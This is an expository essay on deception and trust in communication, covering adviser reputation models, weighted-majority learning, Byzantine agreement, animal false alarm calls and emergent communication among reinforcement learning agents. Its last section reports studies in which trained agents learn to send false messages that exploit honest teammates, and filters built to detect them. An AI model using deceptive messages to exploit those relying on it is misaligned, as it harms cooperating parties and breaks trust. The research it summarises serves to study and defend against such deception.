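Keeping a record can also distort what honest advisers say. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, an investor asks an adviser about a risky asset, sees how it performs, and later asks him about another decision. The adviser's private signal about the asset is right with a known probability, taken here to be 75%. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants. A biased one has surplus stock to sell and always wants her to invest more. The investor initially thinks the two types are equally likely.

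Suppose an honest adviser reports his signal truthfully and a biased one recommends every asset. Bayes' rule then gives the investor these beliefs after she sees the outcome:

| Advice and outcome | Probability that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|
| Recommended the asset, and it did well | 43% |
| Recommended the asset, and it did badly | 20% |
| Advised against the asset, whatever it did | 100% |

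Recommending the asset damages the adviser's reputation even if he turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend assets more often. An honest adviser wants the investor's trust only so that he can help her. If he truthfully reports good news about the asset, she makes a better decision now but trusts him less next time. If he advises against it instead, she will listen to him later, when he may have something more important to tell her.

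With these numbers, and with both decisions equally important to a biased adviser, Morris's formulas imply that an honest adviser stays truthful unless the later decision matters to him more than about twelve times as much as the present one. Beyond that, he must lie at least some of the time. His warnings then tell the investor less, and a biased adviser has less reason to set himself apart from an honest one by recommending everything. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the advice carries no information. This outcome is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the loss.

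Sobel's enemy wants the investor to buy bad assets and avoid good ones. Because he has no favourite recommendation for an honest adviser to steer clear of, telling the truth never makes an honest adviser look worse. In Morris's model, an honest adviser can also tell the truth if his information is perfect or if he can prove afterwards what he knew.

Keeping a record can make biased advisers behave better and helps the investor identify them, but it can also make honest advisers more cautious. If honest advisers stay truthful, she benefits. If they become so cautious that the advice is worthless, she would do better to promise to ignore the record, assuming she could keep that promise.

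### Weighting sources by their mistakes

A receiver who knows nothing about her sources' motives can still judge them by their track records. Littlestone and Warmuth gave a simple rule for this in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994). Each source starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the sources answer a yes-or-no question, and the receiver picks the answer with more total weight behind it. Once she learns the truth, she halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

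Suppose three analysts, A, B and C, predict each day whether a share will rise. A and B make occasional mistakes. C is right for the first five days and lies every day after that.

| Day | Wrong | Weights of A, B, C | Weight on the right answer | Weight on the wrong answer | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | right |
| 2 | A | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | right |
| 3 | B | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | right |
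| 4 | A | 0.5, 0.25, 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | right |
| 5 | A | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | right |
| 6 | C | 0.125, 0.25, 1 | 0.375 | 1 | wrong |
| 7 | C | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | wrong |
| 8 | C | 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | right |

C's good record gives it enough weight to overrule the other two analysts, so it deceives her twice before they outweigh it. A simple majority vote would have been right on all eight days, because only one analyst was wrong each day. Weighting works better than a simple vote when poor sources outnumber a good one.

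The algorithm comes with a limit on the receiver's mistakes, whatever the sources do. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. If there are N sources, the total after M mistakes is therefore at most N(3/4)ᴹ. A source that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total. Combining the two gives

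M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

This limit holds for every source, so the source with the fewest mistakes gives the tightest one. B made two mistakes over the eight days, so the formula allows the receiver eight, which means she could be wrong every day. Over 1,000 days, if the best of three analysts made ten mistakes, she would make at most 27. The proof doesn't assume that the sources are honest or independent. But it limits her mistakes only relative to those of the best source, so it doesn't protect her if all three analysts lie.

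The formula also counts mistakes without considering how much money each one loses. Suppose the receiver gains £1 for a right decision and loses £1 for a wrong one, except on day 6, when the stake is £100. She makes £5 over the first five days, loses £101 over days 6 and 7, and makes £1 on day 8, leaving her £95 down. She made only two mistakes, but C chose when to cause them, as the enemy in Sobel's model would.

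She could reduce weights according to the money at stake. Hedge, a later version of the algorithm by Freund and Schapire (1997), does this. The receiver follows a source picked at random in proportion to its weight, and she cuts weights more after expensive mistakes. If she halves a weight for a mistake at the largest stake, her expected loss is at most 1.39 times the best source's loss plus 2.2 times the largest stake. With three sources and a largest stake of £100, the second term is £220, so the guarantee still permits the disaster on day 6. Because the algorithm learns from losses, it can't protect her from the first big one, and before a decision of that size she needs some check other than the source's record on small decisions.

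### Agents who have to agree among themselves

A receiver can track how accurate its advisers are only if it learns the truth after each round. Sometimes several agents have to agree on a plan before anyone knows who is lying. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where generals surrounding a city communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his.

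Three generals can't guarantee this if one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander gave them different orders or the other lieutenant is lying.

When one of four generals is a traitor, a majority vote solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell each other what they heard. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still hears the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three end up with two votes for "attack" and one for "retreat", so they still act together.

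The generals can cope with m traitors only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals in total, so ten generals can tolerate three traitors but not four. This limit disappears if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, because a lieutenant then can't misreport the commander's order. A single receiver who hears every source directly needs only more honest sources than liars, provided all the honest sources know the answer.

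Agreement alone doesn't make the plan good. If a loyal commander has bad information, the procedure ensures that everyone follows his mistaken order.

### Sources that copy one another

All these counts treat each agent as a separate source. Suppose one of ten agents is a liar, and four honest agents repeat his claim without checking it. Five agents now support the claim. The threshold of three liars doesn't cover this case, because an honest agent who passes on a falsehood does the same damage as a liar.

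Copying also removes the benefit of asking more sources. If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

The receiver can lose more if she mistakes the copies for independent sources. Suppose fresh and stale fish are equally likely, and three waiters who are each right 70% of the time all say the fish is fresh. If they checked separately, the odds that it is fresh are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If two of them only repeated the third, the probability is still 70%. The diner who has to be more than 80% sure then orders because she thinks she has three independent opinions, and she loses 0.5 on average.

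Copies slow down the weighted majority algorithm too. If four other analysts had repeated everything C said, the five of them would have had a combined weight of 5 on day 6, instead of C's weight of 1. C would have deceived the receiver on four days instead of two. Littlestone and Warmuth's limit still holds, but it rises with the number of sources, including those that add no information.

Sources can depend on each other without copying. The head of department and his deputy both want more money, so a high figure from both of them proves little more than a high figure from one. Two language models trained on the same documents may repeat the same error without exchanging a message. Agreement is better evidence when the sources have different interests and different ways of finding out. To judge this, the receiver needs to know where each claim first came from and who passed it on. A source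 that repeats a claim counts as separate evidence only if it checked the claim independently.

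## Alarm calls that are sometimes false

A receiver who distrusts an adviser usually loses little by ignoring him, but an animal that ignores an alarm call may die. Animals therefore have a strong reason to respond even to a caller that often lies. Some callers exploit this by giving an alarm when no predator is near, then taking the food that others leave behind.

### Who gives false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, a small black African bird, steals food from meerkats and from pied babblers, which are group-living birds. The biologist Tom Flower tracked 50 ringed drongos in the Kalahari Desert for eleven months. According to National Geographic, food stolen from these two species supplied about a quarter of the drongos' calories, and half of the thefts involved a false alarm. Science News reports that each drongo has between 9 and 32 kinds of alarm call, many of which imitate other species.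 Drongos often give honest warnings too, so neighbours that ignore them risk missing a real threat.

Tufted capuchin monkeys do the same to members of their own group. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) put banana pieces on hanging platforms for a group of 23 to 28 wild capuchins in Argentina. Observers followed one or two monkeys at a time until the food ran out, for a total of 499 observation periods. They counted an alarm as deceptive only if they saw nothing that the caller could have mistaken for a snake or a cat, nobody was attacking the caller, and no other monkey had just given an alarm.

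Monkeys gave deceptive alarms in 25 of the 499 periods, and the caller was low-ranking in 24 of them. A high-ranking monkey doesn't need the trick, because it can drive others off the food. In 20 of the 25 cases the caller was within 2 metres of a platform with food, although these callers spent only 43% of their time that close. At least one neighbour fled in 10 cases, and in 7 of those the caller probably got more to eat.

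Wheeler calls these alarms "functionally deceptive", a term that describes their effect and leaves the caller's intentions open. A monkey may have learned that calling tends to bring food, without any idea of what its neighbours believe. It may also call out of stress when stronger monkeys keep it away from the bananas.

### When a warning is worth obeying

Suppose a babbler hears an alarm and must either flee or stay. Fleeing for nothing costs it c, mainly in lost food. If the predator is real, staying leaves the babbler worse off by L than fleeing would have. If a share p of these alarms is true, a babbler that flees expects to lose (1 − p)c, and one that stays expects to lose pL. It should therefore flee if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which gives

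p > c/(c + L).

*The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) uses the same comparison to work out when one species should respond to another's alarms.

If L is fifty times c, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%. When two alarms in every hundred are true, a babbler that always flees loses 98c on needless escapes, while one that never flees loses 100c by ignoring two real predators, so fleeing is slightly better. In general, a listener does better to flee as long as it hears fewer than L/c false alarms for every true one.

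This is why deception can persist without destroying the response it depends on. The victim loses a little food to each false alarm, but responding to the occasional true one may save its life. The thieves can still take most of the benefit. With L at 50c, the value of communication is 4.1c per alarm if 10% are true, but only 0.02c if 2% are true. The professor who padded his recommendations with weak students similarly left the recruiter with no benefit. Unlike the professor, a drongo shares its listeners with other callers. It keeps the food from an extra false alarm, but all the callers suffer from the loss of trust, so together they could push the share of true alarms below the threshold for responding.

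Babblers may gain much more than they lose by heeding drongos' alarm calls, even though some are false. All About Birds' *Thieves With Benefits* describes research suggesting that the relationship between the two birds is closer to mutual benefit than to parasitism.

If an alarm is true 2% of the time, a predator is probably absent when an animal hears it, so it is unclear what the alarm means. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) separates the information in a signal from its "functional content", the states that make it worthwhile for both sides to keep using the signal. On this account the alarm can still mean "predator", because the rare true cases make fleeing worthwhile.

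Listeners should stop responding if the share of true alarms falls below the threshold, or if the threshold rises. It rises when fleeing means giving up a better meal. An animal that is good at spotting predators also gains less from others' warnings. Turner and colleagues add an exception for places where predators are extremely common. The simple rule favours fleeing there, but an animal that kept fleeing would run out of energy, so it may do better to ignore some alarms and keep feeding.

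An animal loses less by looking around than by running away, so looking around is worthwhile even when a smaller share of alarms are true. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, compared how tufted capuchins reacted to alarms with no visible cause when they were at banana platforms and when they were away from contested food.

| Reaction | Away from contested food (44 alarms) | At the platforms (105 alarms) |
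|---|---|---|
| Fled | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| Only looked around | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| No reaction | 47.7% | 70.5% |

The monkeys fled much less often at the platforms, but they looked around almost as often. A monkey that only looks around keeps its place at the food, so the caller gains nothing.

### Sorting alarms by context and by sound

A listener that can tell kinds of alarm apart can apply the threshold to each kind separately. Suppose L is 50c, and a bird hears 20 alarms from its own group, of which 10 are true, and 80 from outsiders, of which one is true. If it can't tell them apart, it should flee at every alarm, because 11% are true. This leaves it 461c better off than always staying. Fleeing only at its own group's alarms leaves it 490c better off than always staying, even though it ignores one real predator.

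Capuchins seem to judge an alarm by where they hear it. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) recorded alarms that monkeys gave in response to predators (mostly models), during aggression, and at feeding platforms with no apparent cause, which they treated as deceptive. After they accounted for differences between individual monkeys, a statistical classifier matched only 37% of the calls to the correct situation, compared with 33% expected by chance. When they played recordings to monkeys that weren't competing for food, the monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 deceptive alarms and 10 of 12 predator alarms. The sound of deceptive alarms therefore can't explain why monkeys ignored most alarms at the platforms.

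Wheeler and Hammerschmidt leave open whether the monkeys disbelieve alarms at contested food or pay less attention to every kind of call there. In Wheeler's earlier work, monkeys more than 2 metres from a feeding platform fled after 2 of 54 alarms, compared with 4 of 17 for those right beside one. He had expected the opposite, because monkeys further from the food had less to lose by fleeing.

Other monkeys may not discount alarms near food at all. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023) found higher rates of both apparently deceptive alarms and responses when competition for food was high. It found too little evidence to say that listeners had any defence.

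When researchers played pied babblers the same type of alarm three times, the birds ignored it by the third, according to a later report by National Geographic. They fled again if the third alarm imitated a different species. Drongos take advantage of this by changing their calls. They did so in about three quarters of 151 repeated attempts to rob the same victim, according to Live Science's *Sly Birds Cleverly 'Cry Wolf' to Steal Food*. National Geographic gives the figure as 74 of the 151 attempts, which is probably a mistake for 74%.

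When a drongo switches to a new alarm call, that call has no history of false alarms. A receiver that weights sources by their past mistakes would fail in the same way if a source could return under a new name.

### Siberian jays and the identity of the caller

Siberian jays live in small groups and defend territories where they store food for the winter. When they find a perched hawk, they call and harass it. Jays from neighbouring territories sometimes give the same call when there is no hawk, so that they can get at the food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, report that these false alarms occur about once every five days, while jays encounter a perched hawk about once every 8.5 months. If each hawk prompts one true alarm, about 2% of the alarms are true.

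Cunha and Griesser tested whether jays judge an alarm by who gives it. In northern Sweden, they recorded 40 breeding jays calling at a stuffed sparrowhawk. They then waited until a breeding jay was alone at a feeder with pig fat, and played it a recording from a loudspeaker 3 to 4 metres away. They measured how long the jay took to leave and to come back.

In 2014 they tested 12 jays, in six pairs that had lived in the same group two to five years earlier. Each jay heard its former companion and a stranger from a group at least 6 kilometres away, in either order and at least two days apart. In 2015 they used 28 pairs of neighbours that had never lived together, and compared responses to a neighbour and to a stranger. They also timed undisturbed visits to the feeder in 2017.

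| Alarm from | Average time before leaving | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member (2014) | 0.3 s | 437 s |
| Stranger (2014) | 9.2 s | 184 s |
| Neighbour (2015) | 20.1 s | 193 s |
| Stranger (2015) | 15.2 s | 132 s |
| No alarm (2017) | 45.1 s | 68 s |

The jays fled almost instantly when a former companion gave an alarm call, and stayed away for about seven minutes. They did not respond this way to neighbours or strangers, whom they treated alike. Familiarity alone cannot explain this, because jays meet their neighbours about once a day. Nor can distrust only of birds that had deceived them, because the jays would then have fled from strangers' alarms. They seem to trust birds with which they have shared a territory, and so had few conflicts of interest. The weighted majority algorithm, in contrast, gives every new source full weight until it makes a mistake.

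The jays left sooner after a neighbour's or stranger's alarm than when undisturbed, so they didn't completely ignore these calls. However, Cunha and Griesser timed the undisturbed visits in a different year. A jay may use the extra seconds before it leaves to check for a hawk itself. Neither kinship nor how long two birds had lived together made a detectable difference, but with a sample of 12 jays, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

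It is also unclear how the jays recognise a trustworthy caller. Former group members' calls sound more alike than those of neighbours or strangers, so a jay might compare a call with its own instead of remembering who gave it. If so, a neighbour that learned to imitate the group's calls could fool the jay.

In an earlier experiment, breeding jays with young birds beside them always fled when strangers gave alarm calls. Cunha and Griesser suggest that this helps the young learn what the call means. It also gives intruders a reason to keep giving false alarms, since one that fails with a lone adult may work on a family.

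### How much common interest a signal needs

These animals share some interests with their listeners, which keeps the alarms informative. An animal trying to steal food wants the listener to leave whether or not a predator is near. If animals called only in that situation, an alarm would reveal nothing about predators and listeners should ignore it.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measured how much the sender's and receiver's interests must agree, in general, for signals to be informative. In their games, a sender sees which of three equally likely states is present and sends one of three signals, and a receiver chooses one of three acts. Sending a signal doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. They drew each side's payoff for every act in every state at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99.

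Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's main measure of common interest is based on whether sender and receiver prefer the same act in each pair of acts, in each state. The score is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they disagree on every pair. The researchers generated 1,500 games at each level of this score and used a computer to search for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry mutual information about the state. The search could miss some equilibria, so their counts may be too low.

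The share of games with at least one such equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It stayed below 100% even with complete agreement, because in about a ninth of those games the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has nothing to learn. A small share of games had informative equilibria even at zero common interest. The table shows one of them, with the sender's payoff listed first.

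| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the sender sends signal X in state 1, signal Y in state 3, and each half the time in state 2. The receiver answers X with act 1. She would prefer act 3 in state 1, but it would earn her nothing in state 2, which is the state a third of the time when she receives X. After Y, all three acts earn her 2 on average, so she is willing to choose act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. Given these responses, the sender can't gain by changing his signals.

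The receiver's acts carry 0.67 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the state. But the signals are worth nothing to her, because she earns 3.33 on average with them and would earn the same by always choosing act 1. The sender earns 3 in both cases. The informative equilibrium is fragile because the receiver can switch to always choosing act 1 without lowering her payoff.

The two sides in this game aren't complete opponents. In state 1 they disagree about which act is best, but act 1 gives each of them 5 out of a possible 6. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter measure, which adds an imaginary act that gives each side its average payoff in that state. In state 1 both sides prefer act 1 to this average, so the game scores above zero on this measure. Signals can still carry information in some games that score zero on the stricter measure, but in their example the signals raise the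 receiver's average payoff only from 5 to 5.05.

### Whether honesty has to be costly

Many biologists have used costly signalling theory to explain why animals with conflicting interests signal honestly. According to this theory, a signal stays honest if sending it harms a liar more than an honest sender, or benefits the liar less. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez show that signals can stay informative without such harm. In their games, sending a signal doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, and partly shared interests are often enough. Crawford and Sobel had already shown this for an adviser with a small bias.

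Signal costs may still matter when interests conflict strongly, because informative equilibria without costs are then rare and, in the two examples, benefit the receiver very little. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez make no claim about games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. They also warn that evolution may not find or maintain the equilibria they identified, and that their random payoffs don't represent situations animals face. They cite work by Zollman and colleagues in which very small differences in cost keep signals partly honest, which is a possibility between free signals and very costly ones.

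Costly signalling is a poor explanation for the honesty of alarm calls in particular. A caller that has seen a real predator may attract the predator's attention, while a thief that calls with no predator nearby avoids that danger, so lying may be less risky than telling the truth.

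## Communication channels learned by reinforcement learning agents

Learning software can start with no shared code, unlike a drongo, which can cheat a babbler because an alarm call already means something to both birds. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than usual. Researchers in emergent communication give such agents a channel of arbitrary symbols and see whether the symbols come to mean anything. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes these models as starting with random parameters and no list of words.

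### How a symbol gets its meaning

Suppose the waiter and the diner are two such learners, and the waiter can send only X or Y. By chance, he sends X on 55% of evenings when the fish is fresh and 45% of evenings when it is stale. Also by chance, she orders the fish 55% of the time after X and 45% after Y.

If the sender earns a reward whenever the receiver chooses well, X works better for him when the food is fresh and Y when it is stale, so he gradually learns to use them that way. The receiver then gains more by ordering after X, which gives the sender a stronger reason to use the two symbols differently. X ends up meaning "fresh", though it would have meant "stale" if the early chance choices had gone the other way.

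If he earns a bonus on every portion instead, X works better for him on stale evenings too, so he learns to send it every evening and it gives her no information. Once she stops responding to it, neither symbol earns him more than the other. Learners also start by sending random messages, so a channel forms only if both sides gain from moving away from randomness.

### Negotiators with nothing to say

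Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had pairs of agents divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. With a fixed limit of ten turns, one agent could wait and then make a lopsided final offer that the other had to accept, so the researchers drew the limit at random between 4 and 10.

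In some versions the agents saw each other's binding proposals. In others they could exchange only cheap talk, in the form of strings of meaningless symbols. Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents earned the combined value of both shares. The scores below are the pair's combined reward as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
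|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents compromised when they could see proposals, but they made no use of the symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, claimed the whole pool. The researchers trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the symbols. For the agent that moved second, it guessed 25% of the values correctly in selfish pairs and 81% in prosocial pairs, against 20% by chance. For the agent that moved first, it did little better than chance in either kind of pair. In prosocial pairs, the second agent revealed its values and the first worked out the best division.

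The symbols raised the prosocial pairs' score by only 0.04, because these pairs already did well without communicating. Adding visible proposals then lowered their score from 0.99 to 0.92. Blackwell's argument rules out such a loss for a receiver who knows the sender's rule and responds optimally, but learning agents can get stuck with a poor strategy. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on the ready-made proposals and so failed to develop the symbols.

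Cao and colleagues conclude that agents need to cooperate for language to emerge, and cite Crawford and Sobel in support. Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't support so strong a claim, because a sender with a small bias still gives the receiver some information. Cao and colleagues also suspected that selfish agents failed to communicate partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for lying.

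In another experiment in the same paper, one agent negotiated with a community of ten, and in some runs it could tell its partners apart by a name tag. When a selfish agent moved first, exchanged proposals and had only one prosocial partner in the community, it earned 81% of its possible reward from that partner without name tags and 96% with them. It had worked out which partners were generous from their behaviour alone. The agent used its partners' identities to take more from them, whereas Siberian jays use a caller's identity to avoid being cheated.

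### How much conflict a channel can survive

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, varied the degree of conflict between agents instead of making them either selfish or prosocial. The sender sees its own target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the distance in degrees between that point and its own target. The distance between the two targets is fixed within each version of the game and ranges across versions from 0°, where the agents' interests match completely, to 180°, where one agent's gain is the other's loss.

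Without a message, the receiver misses either target by 90° on average. If the targets are 120° apart and the receiver ends up halfway between them, it misses each by only 60°, so both agents gain from the message. If the receiver goes where the sender wants, it misses its own target by 120° and would have done better to ignore the message. The paper separates communication from manipulation because a message that strongly affects the receiver may still harm it.

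Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents with partly opposed interests learned to communicate using standard learning algorithms. They communicated less as the conflict grew, and communication faded at about 120°. Noukhovitch and colleagues also reran Cao and colleagues' negotiation game and found that the agents had too little to gain from communicating, so selfishness alone didn't explain why they failed to do it. After a small change to the rules, competing agents used the channel.

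In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, communication also weakened as interests diverged. But in Sreenivas and Larson's grid world, where the sender couldn't stay silent, advice kept some value even between opponents.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages predicted what they would do next but had no effect on the other agent. Such messages contain information but have no value to the receiver. Comparing the receiver's rewards with and without the channel, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids mistaking them for useful communication.

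### A buyer that hides its tastes

Agents can also mislead each other through their actions. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2022) models a buyer that picks an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for both fruits, and the buyer has to buy one. Each agent plans ahead using a model of the other, which the paper calls a theory of mind, whereas Cao's negotiators discover a code by trial and error.

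The simplest buyer ignores the seller. A trusting seller assumes it faces this buyer and infers the buyer's tastes from the first choice. A savvy buyer anticipates that inference and chooses accordingly. A sceptical seller allows for this.

Suppose the apple is 6 steps away and the orange is 4, each step costs the buyer 1, and neither side makes random errors (in the paper, the buyer does). The buyer values the apple at r and the orange at 10 − r, where r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The two prices must also add up to 10. A naive buyer takes the apple if r is above 6. A trusting seller earns most on average by charging 6.50 for the apple if it sees the buyer take the apple, and 4 for the apple if it sees the buyer take the orange.

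If a buyer with r = 7 picks the apple, it gains 1 at once and another 0.50 when it buys an apple later, for a total of 1.50. If it picks the orange, it loses 1 at once but later gets a 7-point apple for 4, for a total of 2. A savvy buyer therefore picks the orange unless r is above 7.25.

A sceptical seller charges 7.25 for the apple if the buyer first picks the apple, and 4.31 if the buyer first picks the orange. The table gives the seller's average revenue, which would be 5.00 if the seller couldn't see the buyer's first choice.

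| Buyer | Seller | Bits in the buyer's choice | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Trusting | 0.97 | 5.65 |
| Savvy | Trusting | 0.85 | 5.49 |
| Savvy | Sceptical | 0.85 | 5.71 |

The savvy buyer reveals fewer bits of information, and a trusting seller earns less from them. But a sceptical seller earns more from the savvy buyer than a trusting seller does from a naive one. The savvy buyer takes the apple only when it likes apples very much, so the sceptical seller can charge it more for them. An even more sophisticated buyer would anticipate the sceptical seller's prices and plan its choices accordingly, as far as those prices allow.

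In the full model, Alon and colleagues likewise find that savvy buyers reduce the mutual information between their tastes and their actions, and that suspicious sellers reinterpret those actions or ignore them. Other researchers had produced similar behaviour by directly rewarding agents for hiding their intentions, whereas these buyers cared only about fruit and prices.

### A liar joins an honest team

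In Cao's experiment, the selfish agents learned together from the start, so they never developed a meaningful code that could be exploited. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first let a cooperative team develop a working code and then introduced a selfish agent.

The agents move around a grid and see only what is near them. Each one turns what it sees into a list of numbers and sends the list to the agents within range. Those agents pass information on, so an agent can also learn from others further away. The channel is differentiable, which means the training algorithm can calculate how a slight change in a message would change the listeners' actions. This gives a sender much more precise guidance than it would get from trying out symbols and waiting for a reward.

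In the coverage task, six agents earn a reward for each cell they are the first to visit. In the split version, only cells in the right-hand half count. In the path-planning task, 16 agents try to reach their own goals and stay there, and no two can occupy the same cell.

After training the team, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own success. They trained this newcomer while keeping the others fixed, then let the team train again with the newcomer present. The table gives average returns per agent, with the newcomer's in brackets.

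| Situation | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Honest team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Newcomer can't send messages | 58.6 (45.5) | 47.5 (27.6) | 28.0 (17.8) |
| Newcomer sends messages | 45.6 (103.7) | 34.8 (90.9) | 8.9 (37.7) |
| Team trained again | 60.8 (32.9) | 50.8 (10.4) | 27.1 (5.6) |

The newcomer's messages more than doubled its own return in every task and pushed the team's average below that of an honest team without messages. The gap between the two teams is small in split coverage compared with the variation in the results, but very large in path planning.

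In the two coverage tasks, the lies mostly moved rewards from the honest agents to the newcomer. In ordinary coverage, the five honest agents lost a total of about 65, and the newcomer gained 58. In path planning, the 15 honest agents lost a total of about 287 while the newcomer gained 20, apparently because a lie that clears one agent's path can send many others the wrong way.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a program to reconstruct, from a cooperative agent's message, what that agent had seen. The honest agents' messages decoded into roughly what they had seen, but the newcomer's gave a false picture of the ground it had covered, which made its teammates' estimates of the covered area wrong.

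Nobody had programmed the newcomer to lie or to harm the team. When the researchers put it in a separate area where it didn't compete with the others for cells, its messages didn't affect anyone's performance.

The team was vulnerable to false messages because every message in its training had come from a partner with the same goal. Believing a message always helped, so the agents had no reason to learn to check messages against the sender's actions or to keep a fallback for when they were false. Their trust happened to be justified until the sender's rule changed. The team then responded strongly to false messages because training had taught it to rely on honest ones.

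Training the team again recovered most of the loss. It also left the newcomer worse off than if it had never been able to send messages, perhaps because the team had learned to work around the newcomer. The newcomer doesn't seem to have learned any new lies during this stage. In both rounds, the side that trained last gained, and the side that stayed fixed lost as a result.

Work on other games suggests that the newcomer could find another lie. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained an agent against one attacker. The agent learned to resist that attacker but remained vulnerable when they trained a new one from scratch.

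### Messages that only confuse

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found that a channel can be dangerous even when its symbols have no agreed meaning. In their zero-sum game, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to find it. The researchers trained the two against each other, froze the aggressor, and trained a new defender to exploit it.

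This attack worked only when the game included a channel for meaningless symbols. Ten symbols were too few, but with 50 or more, the new defender earned almost twice as much as the aggressor's usual opponent. A perfect aggressor would ignore every symbol, since its opponent has no reason to help it. This aggressor had never learned to ignore them completely, and unfamiliar messages probably disturbed its other decisions. The simplest protection in a game of pure conflict is to remove the channel.

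Training the aggressor against several opponents also helped. An aggressor trained against only two did about as well against a new attacker as an ordinary aggressor does against its usual opponent, provided the attacker had trained no longer than the aggressor. Using two opponents triples the amount of training, because the extra opponents have to train too. Attackers that trained for twice as long as the aggressor had a small advantage over it.

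### Filters on incoming messages

A team that has to keep its channel open can filter the messages instead. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, weight each message by how likely it is to be true, judging partly by its consistency with other information. In one of their settings with six agents, the honest agents had these average returns:

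| Team | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| One "naive" liar | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| One "omniscient" liar | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The filter lowers an honest team's return by 0.3, which is well within the variation between runs. It recovers about 90% of the loss caused by the naive liar but only 20% of the loss caused by the omniscient one, presumably because a better-informed liar can make its messages consistent with what the others know. With the filter, the naive liar's own return fell from 15.7 to 8.6, while the omniscient liar's fell only from 15.4 to 15.1. A cruder filter based on the median message lowered the honest team's return from 12.0 to 8.5, so using it all the time would reduce the return by more than half as much as the naive liar does.

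Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a receiver could also check whether a sender behaves as its messages imply. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) built such a filter for Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. Each agent has to send what it sees in a readable form. The receiver works out what it would do if it saw the same thing, then watches what the sender does. If the sender's move is much worse than the best move given what it claims to see, the receiver treats it as inconsistent and trusts the sender less.

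For example, an agent that wants the eastern cells for itself might claim that the team has already covered them. If that were true, the agent would have no reason to go east. When it goes there anyway, its teammates start to ignore its messages.

With one selfish agent and three honest ones, the team covered about as much ground with this behaviour check as with a simplified version of the earlier message filter under ideal conditions. Piazza and Behzadan report the recovery as curves and don't give a single number for it. They then retrained the team, which changed the code its members used. The older type of filter stopped helping, probably because it had learned to recognise the old honest messages and rejected the new ones. The behaviour check kept working without being retrained.

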